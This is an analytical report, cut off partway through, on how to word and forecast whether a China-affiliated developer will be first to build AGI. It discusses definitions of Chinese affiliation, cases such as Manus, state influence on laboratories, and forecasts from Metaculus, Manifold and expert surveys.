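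Governments may have stronger reasons to stay silent. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) attributes an all-out race to the belief that the first state to reach AGI would gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. A government that believed this might hide its success while it built up the advantage, because an announcement would invite rivals to steal or sabotage the system. If China announced AGI while it still needed foreign chips, it would also risk tighter export controls. A government might instead falsely claim to have AGI, to impress its citizens or deter an enemy.

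Companies find it harder than state programmes to keep advances secret, because they need revenue. A Chinese company that publishes a model's weights cannot hide what that model can do, though it can keep a stronger one private. Secrecy is therefore a bigger problem for forecasts about state programmes than about companies like Moonshot or DeepSeek.

A developer can also announce a system without calling it AGI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" days before Brockman welcomed the AGI era, according to Hermes. Under RAND's question 1705, a government's announcement of "superintelligence" would not have counted unless it also included the term "AGI", even though superintelligence usually means something more capable than AGI.

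### A model wording

People who ask who will be first mostly want to know who will *have* AGI first, because a laboratory can put a system to work as soon as it exists. The date a system first existed is hard to prove, but a developer can prepare evidence by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the model's files, when it finishes the model. Changing a single weight would produce a different hash, and the hash does not reveal the weights. If outsiders later test files that match the hash, they know the same model existed on the day the developer published it. The hash should also cover the supporting software, which made a large difference to Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.

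The following wording uses that date where there is evidence for it. A question writer would still have to add a test for AGI and define "China-affiliated entity".

> **If any AI system passes the test before 1 January 2041, will a China-affiliated entity have been the first to have such a system?** A system passes only if people independent of its developer test it successfully. An announcement is neither necessary nor sufficient, and nobody has to use the word "AGI". A developer has the system from the earliest date on which independent evidence, such as a published hash, shows that the version that passed existed. Without such evidence, the date is the day the successful outside test began. All dates use Coordinated Universal Time. The question names three judges in advance, who settle disputes by majority vote. One year after the first system passes, the judges compare all the systems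 that have passed by then, and later discoveries do not change the answer. If the earliest Chinese and non-Chinese dates are less than seven days apart, or the evidence cannot put them in order, the result is a tie and the question resolves No. Joint work belongs to the developer that led the research, but if a China-affiliated entity and another developer shared the lead, their system counts as a tie. If no system passes before the deadline, the judges annul the question.

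This wording asks for a conditional probability. Multiplying the answer by the chance that some system passes before 2041 gives the joint one.

In the hypothetical 2031 race, the American company comes first if it published a hash in January as evidence of its system. Without that evidence, its system is dated to 1 September and the Chinese company comes first. A state programme that had a system in 2030 but kept it secret until 2035 would come after both companies.

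## What would count as Chinese

The model question about who will be first still needs a definition of "China-affiliated entity", because a Chinese technology company may have a parent in the Cayman Islands, shareholders in New York and computers in Malaysia. Within about a year and a half, the start-up Manus moved from Beijing to Singapore, became part of an American company and then had a Beijing parent again. Most of the leading laboratories seem easy to classify without a definition, and nobody doubts that DeepSeek or Moonshot is Chinese.

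### What existing questions do

Many forecasting questions do not define "Chinese". Accrue's *Will a Chinese AI model become #1 by June 30?* lists a question on the betting exchange Polymarket that paid out if "any model owned by a Chinese company" had the highest score on a public leaderboard by the end of June 2026. The rules specify the leaderboard, the deadline to the minute and what happens in a tie, but not what makes a company Chinese. A similar question on Kalshi, another betting exchange, refers only to "a Chinese LLM". Solflare's *Will a Chinese AI model be #1 this year?* reports that its price was 12% at one point. Sentinel, a team of forecasters who track global risks, gave a 73% chance of "Chinese Fable-level models" by March 2027. They defined "Fable-level" as a score of at least 160 on a capability index but did not define "Chinese".

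That is probably safe for a question that closes within months, since the few companies that might win are well known, but it is riskier for one that may stay open until 2041. Polymarket's phrase "owned by" also matters, because an American company that retrains a downloaded Chinese model would normally own the result.

Metaculus users have tried several wordings. *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) asked about location, while *When will a Chinese AI Lab train a model* (2023), by the same users, asked about nationality. Both questions resolved on 28 May 2024, so the difference did not matter in this case. *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in a non-Democracy before 2026?* (PeterWildeford, 2023) used a broader category and resolved Yes earlier, on 6 September 2023, presumably because a state institute in Abu Dhabi released its Falcon 180B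 model that day.

### Possible tests

American law has more exact definitions, although Congress and federal agencies wrote them to control trade, investment and military purchasing.

Headquarters are the easiest thing to check. The US law on investment in sensitive foreign technology, reproduced by Counsel Stack, covers any company that is incorporated in a "country of concern" or has its principal place of business there. Incorporation alone would be a poor test, because the parent companies of ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent are all registered in the Cayman Islands, which makes it easier for them to raise money from foreigners. The principal place of business is more informative because it depends on where the company is run.

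A test based on ownership needs a threshold, and American rules use several. A telecommunications rule, in CustomsMobile's *§ 2.902*, sets it at 10%. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* (in AGORA) bars the Pentagon from using AI made by DeepSeek or by any company in which High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, holds at least 20%. The investment law uses 50%. The choice matters for TikTok's American business, of which ByteDance kept 19.9% when American investors took control in early 2026. The business would belong to ByteDance under a 10% test but not under a 20% one.

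A majority test can also exclude companies that most people regard as Chinese. Tencent's largest shareholder is Prosus, a Dutch investment group. During the dispute over TikTok, ByteDance said that international investors owned about 60% of the company. ByteDance might therefore not count as Chinese if a question's rules classified shares by the nationality of their final owners.

Legal control avoids some of these problems because it depends on who can make decisions. Chinese law restricts foreign ownership of many internet businesses, so an offshore parent often controls the licensed Chinese company through contracts instead of shares. The telecommunications rule covers such arrangements by including anyone with the power to decide important matters, "whether or not exercised", but outsiders rarely see the contracts. The defence act leaves part of the decision to the Secretary of Defense,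 who determines whether a company is under foreign "ownership, control, or influence", so a forecaster would also have to predict the Secretary's opinion.

A question could instead be based on where the work happens. When the US Commerce Department reviews foreign technology, it considers the location of research and development facilities as well as headquarters, according to GovInfo (2023). The nationality of employees is less useful. WireScreen, which sells data on corporate ownership, notes that Commerce does not treat employing citizens of a rival country as enough by itself to trigger a review. If it did, the category would be very large. MacroPolo, a former think tank in Chicago, found that 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than in the United States.

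Another option is to go by where the computers are. A Manifold question listed by Mantic is whether the media will report a very large training run "in China" before 2027. That is a reasonable question about Chinese data centres but a weak test of who built a model.

Finally, a question could count as Chinese anyone who acts on the Chinese state's behalf. The Commerce Department's definition in US federal regulations first covers agents of a foreign adversary "wherever located". This would include a secret contractor in Dubai, but state direction is the hardest of the tests to verify from outside.

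Using an official list would save the question writer from choosing a definition. The defence act does this in part, by covering AI companies on two government blacklists. But a list leaves out companies too new for officials to have noticed, and it may include Russian or Iranian ones. Governments also change lists and the rules attached to them for diplomatic reasons. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its trade restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by blacklisted ones, according to the Federal Register (2025). The department suspended the rule that November, so a forecasting question that used it would have changed meaning twice in three months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027.

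### Manus

Manus makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as booking travel or analysing data. It launched with other developers' models, including Claude, so it was never likely to reach AGI first, but a stronger laboratory could follow the same path.

Engineers at Butterfly Effect, a Beijing company, developed the first version of Manus, released in March 2025. By the middle of that year, a Singapore company owned by a Cayman Islands holding company was in charge. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2026) describes this change as an effort to reach Western capital, and reports that 40 of the 120 employees moved to Singapore while the rest lost their jobs. According to other reports, most of the Chinese staff moved. In December, Meta announced that it was buying Manus, and a Meta spokesman said that no Chinese ownership would remain.

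By then Manus had left China by nearly every test, but the Chinese government disagreed. On 27 April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, prohibited Meta's purchase and told the parties to withdraw it, as Crellin (2026) reported in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*.

The one-line order gave no reasons. Chambers' *Offshore shell onshore roots jurisdiction in the Meta Manus transaction*, written from the viewpoint of a Chinese disputes lawyer, tries to reconstruct them. Chinese law allows the government to review foreign investment made "directly or indirectly" in China. The order referred to the acquisition of the Manus "project" instead of the Singapore company's shares, which suggests that officials saw the product, technology and team as a continuous whole that began in China and was still partly Chinese. On this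 reading, registering a company elsewhere does not change whether its project counts as Chinese. The lawyer concedes that nobody can tell in advance how much connection to China is enough.

Manus followed the order, announcing in August that it was leaving Meta "to comply with regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world" (quoted in *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026). Its early investors, including Tencent, had planned to buy it back, and the company was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). In October it raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital. Ke Yang's *Manus完成新一轮融资 博裕投资、IDG资本领投* (可杨, 2026) identifies the Beijing company as Manus's parent. China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over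 $500 Million Funding Post China's Rejection of Meta's Acquisition* (2026) adds that Manus plans to hire in China and abroad.

A question therefore has to specify the date for determining a developer's affiliation. In February 2026, Manus had an American owner and headquarters in Singapore, but by October its parent company was in Beijing. The order probably also made such cases rarer. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* reports that other start-ups founded in China dropped plans to move abroad, so more future contenders will be clearly Chinese.

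### Other hard cases

Chinese companies that train models in foreign data centres matter much more to the forecast. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in South-East Asia, where they could use Nvidia chips that export controls keep out of China. If the location of the computers decided nationality, an AGI that Alibaba trained in Malaysia would be Malaysian, which few people who ask whether China will be first would accept. Foreign subsidiaries raise the same problem. After reports that OpenAI and Google had sold AI services to blacklisted Chinese groups, a reader of Sentinel's newsletter pointed out that the customers were Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. It makes sense to give a subsidiary the nationality of its parent.

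An American product can also have a Chinese model inside it. Cursor, an American coding tool, reportedly built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. Lee Robinson, a Cursor executive, said in March 2026 that the Chinese base accounted for about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model. The product is American by headquarters and ownership. Yet it would be odd to credit Cursor with AGI if the Chinese base could already pass the test and Cursor had only added an interface. A question writer could set a minimum share of compute, but developers seldom publish the figures. It is easier to test whether the original weights pass by themselves.

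The reverse case is Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, which opened in 1998. Researchers there developed ResNet, an image-recognition design that became one of the most influential in the field. If the laboratory built the first AGI, a test based on the location of staff would make the system Chinese, while a test based on ownership would make it American. Ownership seems the better guide, because Microsoft could decide how to use the system. However, the Chinese government might try to stop Microsoft from taking it out of the country, a possibility that can't be ruled out after the Manus case.

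A definition of "Chinese" needs an explicit rule for Hong Kong and Taiwan. The American investment rules define China to include Hong Kong and Macau, as Fenwick's *NDAA Expands US Trade, Technology, and Security Regulations in 2026* explains. They would cover companies such as SenseTime, which grew out of the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Beijing claims Taiwan but does not govern it, so a forecaster interested in what the Chinese state could control should leave out Taiwanese developers. A Taiwanese manufacturer with most of its factories on the mainland would still count as Taiwanese if its managers ran it from Taipei.

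In the last case, a Chinese state agency steals the weights of an American AGI and runs them. China is not first, because the American developer had AGI earlier, unless the question uses the date of public demonstration and the American company was still keeping its system secret. If the agency instead steals a weaker model and trains it until it qualifies as AGI, China is first.

### Government projects and private companies

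In a government project, officials choose the goal, provide the money and decide who may use the result. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed institute that publishes the Intern models, largely fits this description. DeepSeek, which began with a hedge fund's money, fits it much less well. Most other leading Chinese developers are also private, but the state has several ways to influence them.

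The Communist Party's constitution requires a party organisation wherever at least three party members work, and company law obliges firms to accommodate it. Under the party's rules, the party committee in a state-owned company discusses and decides major matters, while in a private company its formal job is to promote party policy and see that the company obeys the law. Almost every large Chinese company has a party committee, so the presence of one is useless as a test of state control.

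State money is more revealing, but it comes in very different forms. Funds owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in Z.ai in 2025, when it was still called Zhipu. Local governments in China compete to attract promising companies, so such an investment may reflect a mayor's hopes for jobs more than orders from Beijing. The state can also hold a "golden share", a small stake with special rights. In 2021 a company backed by China's internet regulator and other state bodies bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained one of its three board seats. ByteDance has said that the arrangement is for its media licences in China and does not affect its business elsewhere. The other two directors can outvote the state's director, but managers still have good reason to take that director's views into account.

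Chinese law also gives the state powers over companies in which it has no stake. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to help with intelligence work. The Data Security Law lets officials review how companies handle data and restricts exports of data the state considers important. Since 2023, developers of chatbots for the Chinese public have had to assess their products' security, register their algorithms and make their products comply with "core socialist values". The chatbot rules do not apply to in-house research, so they restrict a model's public output more than its capability.

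Press reports give some evidence of how officials use their influence on AI companies. According to the *Financial Times* in August 2025, they encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips. The attempt failed, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training. *The Wall Street Journal* reported earlier that year that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. It later reported that officials had advised two Manus executives not to leave China for the time being. Chambers notes that this was guidance and not a formal ban, and that the Ministry of Commerce said it knew nothing about it.

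In all these cases officials were restricting a company or pushing it towards a policy goal. There is much less public evidence that they choose what the leading laboratories research. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese business site 36Kr in 2023 that his fund had gone into AGI mainly out of curiosity. When he met China's premier, on the day DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the company was already well known in the field, so official attention seems to have followed its success. Secret direction would leave little public evidence, though, and a government that thought AGI was near could become much more demanding.

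For the forecast, it seems right to treat these laboratories as Chinese companies rather than arms of the Chinese government. The state can intervene so broadly that its power to do so cannot determine which companies count as part of the government. China was able to undo Meta's purchase of Manus, but that did not make Manus a government project while Meta owned it. If the question asked only about the government, a win for DeepSeek should count only if officials had taken control before its system first worked. The version considered here asks about the government or any developer linked to China, which mostly avoids this difficulty.

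### How the definition moves the forecast

In an invented example, a forecaster assumes that AGI will arrive and assigns each kind of developer a probability of being first. The example uses three definitions of a Chinese developer. The narrow definition requires a developer to have its headquarters and train its model in mainland China. The middle definition goes by headquarters and control, and includes Hong Kong, regardless of where the computers are. The broad definition covers any developer with a substantial Chinese connection.

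| First developer to reach AGI | Chance | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland company, trained in China | 5% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese state laboratory, trained in China | 1% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mainland company, trained abroad | 3% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hong Kong company | 0.5% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese-founded company that has left China | 0.5% | No | No | Yes |
| American product that needed a Chinese base model | 1.5% | No | No | Yes |
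| American company's laboratory in China | 0.5% | No | No | Yes |
| **China's total** | | **6%** | **9.5%** | **12%** |

The broad definition doubles the forecast, although the forecaster's opinion of every developer stays the same. Half of that increase comes from mainland companies that train models abroad. Unusual cases like Manus carry little probability, so a question writer should worry more about accidentally excluding Alibaba because its chips are in Malaysia, or ByteDance because its investors are American.

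### A model wording for "China-affiliated"

The following definition matches the middle column and fits the model question about who is first.

> **A China-affiliated entity** is (1) any body of the government, the armed forces or the Communist Party of the People's Republic of China; (2) any organisation headquartered in China, meaning that its senior managers direct its work from there; or (3) any organisation anywhere that an entity under (1) or (2) controls, through more than half of the votes or the power to decide what it develops and releases. A subsidiary has the affiliation of the company that controls it, even if its offices are in another country. "China" includes Hong Kong and Macau but not Taiwan. None of these is enough by itself: the place of incorporation, the nationality of founders, staff or shareholders, the location of computers, a minority stake, a party committee, a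 place on an official list, or a legal duty to assist a government. The judges assess affiliation as of the date the developer first had the system. A system belongs to the developer that trained the version that passed the test. If that developer started with someone else's weights, and those weights pass without its further training, the system belongs to the original developer. Copying or stealing a system does not create a new one.

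Under this wording, Manus counted as American while Meta owned it. It is probably China-affiliated again now, but the judges would have to establish where its managers work. Microsoft's Beijing laboratory counts as American. Cursor would win with a model built on Kimi only if Kimi could not pass by itself. The clause about the power to decide what an organisation develops is the most likely to cause disputes, because the judges would have little evidence to examine if a state gave its orders in private.

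## What published forecasts say

No major forecasting site appears to have published a probability that a Chinese developer will reach AGI first. The closest is Metaculus question 39058, "Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?", in which forecasters divide 100% among individual developers. None of the leading options is Chinese, so China's probability can be no higher than what remains after subtracting their shares from 100%.

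### The ceiling on China's chance

The question's six options are Alphabet (Google's parent company), OpenAI, Anthropic, "Other", and two that Metaculus's summary groups as "2 others". China's share can be at most 100% minus the combined share of the three American favourites.

| Forecast | Forecasters | Alphabet | OpenAI | Anthropic | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, August 2025 | 61 | 34.6% | 21.2% | 18.2% | 26.0% |
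| Metaculus, November 2025 | 61 | 35.2% | 21.5% | 17.7% | 25.6% |
| Metaculus, June 2026 | 78 | 33.1% | 21.6% | 26.4% | 18.9% |

In the June figures, "Other" had 10.5%, leaving 8.4% for the two grouped options. If those two are American companies, such as Meta and xAI, every Chinese developer falls under "Other", and the implied chance that a Chinese developer is first is at most 10.5%. If one or both are Chinese, that chance could be as high as 18.9%.

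China's share must be lower than the ceiling, since "Other" also covers Microsoft, Amazon, European companies, governments and companies that do not exist yet. That last group matters because the question stays open until the end of 2075, and even Anthropic and DeepSeek were founded only in 2021 and 2023. If forecasters meant half of "Other" for China, its share is about 5%. Adding half of the two grouped options would raise it to about 9%. These splits are guesses, but they suggest that the typical forecaster on this question gives China roughly 5% to 10%.

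The ceiling fell by 7.1 percentage points between August and June, almost entirely because Anthropic gained 8.2 points. The lost points could have come from xAI or Meta, so the drop does not show that forecasters lowered their estimates for China. There were also 17 more forecasters in June than in August. Metaculus has since listed 98 forecasters on the question, so the shares may have moved again.

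### Markets and government projects

Manifold's play-money market *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?* gives a similar ceiling on China's chances. In November 2025, its 60 traders put OpenAI and Microsoft at 29%, Google at 24%, Anthropic at 12%, xAI at 10% and Meta at 6%. DeepSeek or a Chinese state laboratory would fall under "another specific company", at 10%, or a government, at 9%. Adding the 0.7% for universities and non-profits brings the ceiling to 19.7%. In April 2025, when the market had 51 traders, the same three options totalled 19.9%.

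The agreement with Metaculus is partly a coincidence, because the Manifold market can pay out even if AGI has not been developed. Manifold's markets also differ on the favourite. The Information reported that two had Google DeepMind as the most likely developer of the first AGI, while this one had OpenAI ahead.

The highest published figure for China comes from a market about economic growth, Matthew Barnett's *Where will the "AI revolution" first take place?* on Manifold. In November 2025, with 24 traders, the United States was at 38% and China at 22%. A month later they were at 39% and 22%. The November prices imply a 37% chance for China (22 ÷ 60) if one of those two countries is first.

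The winner is the first country whose real GDP grows because of AI at an annualised rate of more than 30% for at least one quarter, or about 6.8% in three months. Factories, robots and fast adoption would all help, and China could have those without having built the first AGI. A small economy could also reach that rate through a few large investments, which may be why Singapore had 6% and Switzerland 3%. Ireland's GDP rose by about a quarter in 2015, largely because multinational companies moved assets there. China's 22% is therefore a poor estimate of its chance of reaching AGI first, though it suggests that these traders rate China higher when deployment counts.

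On Metaculus, 97 forecasters give an 11% chance that the group responsible for the first AGI will be part of a government project, and 129 give an 87% chance that it will be part of a for-profit corporation. The 11% covers American as well as Chinese government projects, so the implied chance that a Chinese one will be first is at most 11%. The 87% includes the chance that a Chinese company such as Alibaba or Moonshot will be first.

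Forecasters expect governments to try to build AGI. The median date on Metaculus for the launch of a project towards AGI on the scale of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme is February 2028, more than two years before the site's median date for AGI. Manifold's *[Carlini questions] US or China has created a public AI "Manhattan Project"* put the chance of such a project in either country at 42% by 2027 and 77% by 2030, though it had only seven traders in April 2026. Forecasters may think a state project would start too late to win, or that governments would pay private companies to do the work.

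Few forecasters expected Beijing to take over the laboratories soon. In October 2025, Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* gave a 13% chance that the Communist Party would nationalise AI research by late 2026. Forecasters also don't expect an agreement to stop the race. In June 2026, Metaculus gave a 5% chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty before 2030 to limit AGI.

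### What researchers have said

At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI researcher, said that the world's leading AI company in three to five years could be Chinese, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. The word "could" fits almost any probability. Bloomberg reported a more specific estimate from Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, who saw a less than 20% chance that a Chinese company would overtake OpenAI and Anthropic in that period through a fundamental breakthrough.

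Lin's figure is valuable because he knew a leading Chinese laboratory from the inside, and his estimate was still close to the upper limits from Metaculus and Manifold. But he was forecasting a different event. A Chinese company could overtake the Americans in 2029 and lose the lead before AGI arrives, or AGI could arrive in 2028 while the Americans are still ahead. Lin may also have had reasons to sound cautious, since it is easier for a company to complain about a chip shortage when it is behind.

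Some numerical estimates are ambiguous. One blogger wrote that the United States was currently much more likely than China to create transformative AI first, especially if it came within 5 to 15 years, and ended the sentence with "70%". (Transformative AI usually means AI that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did.) The number could be the chance that the United States gets there before China, which would leave up to 30% for China. It could also be the blogger's confidence that the United States is "much more likely" to be first, in which case China's chance depends on what that phrase means. If it means that China has a 10% chance, and the two countries have even chances if the blogger is wrong, China's overall chance would be 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 50%, or 22%.

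A reader suggested replacing the sentence with two probabilities, one for America beating China at any date and one for the case in which transformative AI comes soon. The blogger agreed. In the same post, the blogger put 65% on a sentence that made three claims, that China could matter even in second or third place, that second place might mean being only a year or two behind, and that the gap would probably grow. Asked in another comment which claim the number belonged to, the blogger said all three together, and rated them separately at 90%, 90% and 80%. If the claims are independent, the chance that all three are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 65%, which matches the original number. But readers could not have worked out from the 65% that the blogger gave 80% to a growing gap, the most useful of the three claims for predicting who will be first.

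Forecasts in words are vaguer still. *China-AI forecasts* considers it very unlikely that China will challenge the American lead, which one reader might take as 2% and another as 15%. It argues mainly from long-run economic growth. Among 53 rich countries and territories, excluding oil states and microstates, it counts only Singapore and Hong Kong as non-democracies, so it doubts that China will become rich. That might matter if AGI takes decades, but it is weak evidence about the next few years, when a handful of companies with money and chips will decide the outcome.

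### When forecasters expect AGI

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks China's chances depend heavily on when AI begins to improve itself rapidly. *Why America Wins* predicts that China will be three to six months behind America through 2028. If the rapid self-improvement the group expects in 2027 and 2028 does not come until the 2030s, it agrees that China will be in a strong position. With weak enforcement of export controls, the group expects a slight American lead in 2027 to shrink to almost nothing by 2030. With strict enforcement, it thinks America could keep a strong lead to 2035 and beyond. It does not give a probability that China wins.

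On this view, people who expect AGI later should give China a better chance, and published dates are decades apart. In June 2026 the Metaculus medians were June 2028 for weak AGI and February 2033 for strong AGI. Later in the year they were September 2027 and November 2030, so the strong AGI forecast had moved more than two years closer within months. The gap between the two medians had also shrunk to just over three years, from nearly six in October 2025, which leaves China less time to take the lead between the two milestones. The Information reported even odds on Manifold of AGI arriving before or after 2036.

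Expert panels expect AGI much later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs at most five times as much to run as the human labour it replaces. The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

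Multiplied by the 80%, the experts' figures imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (0.80 × 0.25), and the superforecasters' imply about 40% by 2047 (0.80 × 0.50). Metaculus forecasters gave even odds of AGI by a date in 2030. Much of the difference must come from the definitions, because a system could pass the strong AGI question's four tests long before it beat top professionals in every office job at a reasonable cost. The panel also answered before GPT-6 Astra and the other models of late 2026 came out.

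Superforecasters have raised their estimates considerably since 2022. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that in a tournament that year, they gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed, and a 20.5% chance that he would by 2050. Their later forecast implies a 40% chance of AGI by 2047, about twice as high, though the question was worded differently.

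The institute's published highlights do not include a forecast of which country will be first. Brandt and Segal asked a related question in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, a survey for the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank. In it, 54% of respondents expected dozens of states and other actors to be able to build frontier AI by 2035, while 46% expected only two or three. If the majority is right and AGI takes until then, China will have many more rivals to beat than today's American companies, but the United States will also have lost much of its lead.

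### The record on related questions

Nobody can score the AGI forecasts yet, so the best check on them is how well forecasters have done on questions with earlier deadlines about Chinese AI.

Forecasters did well on whether China would have a frontier AI laboratory before 2026. The question, by dschwarz and will_aldred, attracted 136 forecasters, who put the chance at 83%. It resolved Yes in May 2024, 19 months before the deadline. A common way to score such a forecast is to square its error, which gives 0.17², or about 0.03, on a scale where 0 is perfect and a 50% forecast gets 0.25. This is a good result, but it comes from only one question, and joining the frontier group is much easier than beating everyone in it.

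In a companion question, forecasters on Metaculus (2023) predicted when weak AGI would arrive if China did get such a laboratory. Their median was April 2026. That date has passed and was too early, but they gave a one-in-four chance to dates after April 2029, so it is not a bad miss so far.

Metaculus' *How many months after a Western actor trains a 1e26 FLOP model* (2023) asked how long a Chinese developer would take to train a model with 10^26 operations after a Western developer did. The median was 11.6 months, with the middle half of the forecast between 6.6 and 16.1 months. Only 14 people took part. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3 passed this size in February 2025, so the median implied a Chinese model that size in early 2026. The question is due to resolve in 2030. Training compute is a poor indicator of capability.

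Forecasters seem to have badly underestimated how fast American companies would increase their compute. On a related question, Metaculus forecasters predicted that at the start of 2030, the largest model from a non-authoritarian country would have taken 3.1 × 10^25 more operations to train than the largest from an authoritarian one. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, 16 times the predicted gap.

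Sentinel forecast a 73% chance, with a range of 65% to 80%, of a Chinese Fable-level model by March 2027, defined as one that scores 160 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. That forecast is still open. In April 2026 Sentinel's forecasters had put the average arrival date of an open-source model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos at 15 December 2026, with a 90% range from May 2026 to May 2028. The two forecasts can be consistent, because a forecaster who expects something around December should give it well over a 50% chance of happening by March. Sentinel added that Chinese models would reach this level if current trends continued, but that a shortage of chips could stop them.

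American models had already reached 160, so the 73% is weak evidence that China will reach AGI first. A developer could reach every level nine months after the leader and still have an excellent record on questions like this one.

In 2025 the State of AI Report, an annual review led by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicted that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American ones on a major leaderboard within a year. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) counts the prediction as correct because Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached first place in July on a web development leaderboard run by Arena, a site where users compare models' answers. But before the grading, State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* had required a lead in broad capability and said that "a narrow subtask win does not clear the bar". By that stricter standard, the prediction looks like a miss,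 or a partial success at best.

Chinese developers came close to the lead on a broader measure. In late October, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro had scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of three American models on 53. By mid-November, newer American models held the top places.

The State of AI Report has graded 69 of its predictions since 2018, counting 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. It does not attach probabilities to its predictions, so readers cannot tell whether a 48% hit rate is impressive for bold predictions or poor for safe ones.

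One more question shows why "Other" deserves attention. Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* asked forecasters to choose among six named developers and "another organization". The final forecast gave OpenAI 29%, "another organization" 28%, Google 17% and DeepSeek 6%. An organization outside the six won. The contest was open to small teams with limited computing power, so an outsider had a much better chance than in a race that costs billions of dollars. Still, the crowd was right to leave that much probability for unlisted developers, and the first AGI could also come from one that few people are watching.

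### How reliable the forecasts are

The forecasts that bear most directly on China have the fewest participants. About 1,900 people have forecast the date of strong AGI on Metaculus, but only 98 have forecast who will develop the first AGI, and Barnett's growth market had 25 traders. In groups this small, a few newcomers with strong opinions can noticeably change the result.

Manifold's traders also use play money, which may not be a serious problem. Emile Servan-Schreiber and colleagues found in 2004 that a play-money market predicted American football games about as well as a real-money one. But football traders learn every week whether they were right. Real-money traders have mostly stayed with short-term questions about Chinese AI. Accrue's *Will DeepSeek have a #1 AI model this year?* lists one such market, which had $293,000 in trades and settled at No.

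Even traders who spot a wrong price have little reason to correct it on distant questions. Suppose a trader thinks China's chance in the growth market is 15% when the price is 22%. A share that pays 100 if China does not win costs 78 and is worth 85 to the trader, an expected profit of about 9%. That would be attractive over a month, but the market can stay open until 2070.

Long-range forecasts can have some value. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored predictions that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years ahead, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. The researchers chose subjects that change slowly. Leadership in AI changes within weeks, so it is probably harder to predict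 than nuclear proliferation or border changes.

The crowd is also mostly Western. Of the respondents to Brandt and Segal's survey who gave a location, 84% were in North America and 3% in East Asia and the Pacific. Metaculus and Manifold may be more mixed, but both operate in English. It is unclear which way this biases the forecasts, since many Western observers underrated DeepSeek before January 2025 and some may have overreacted afterwards. Lin's figure of less than 20% is some evidence that Western forecasters are not greatly underestimating China, although it comes from only one person.

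Experts have also underestimated the pace of AI progress generally. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey from November and December 2025 about a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five of the 15 problems, or 33%. The set is small, but the institute had also found that experts underestimated progress on three other benchmarks. If experts are making the same mistake about AGI, it will arrive before their median forecast of 2050, and China will have less time to catch up than their forecasts imply.

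Asking specialists may slightly improve forecasts about Chinese technology. RAND's *How to Forecast China’s Lithography Leap* (2026) compared an expert workshop with a forecasting crowd on whether China would be able to make advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. Both groups identified similar factors, but the experts were slightly more accurate because they put more weight on how little time China had.

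## How a lead in months becomes a probability

Forecasts on Metaculus suggest that China has a 5% to 10% chance of being first to AGI, although its best open-weight model is only about three months behind. These figures could both be right, because turning a lag into a probability also requires an estimate of how much the order could still change before somebody reaches AGI.

### The basic calculation

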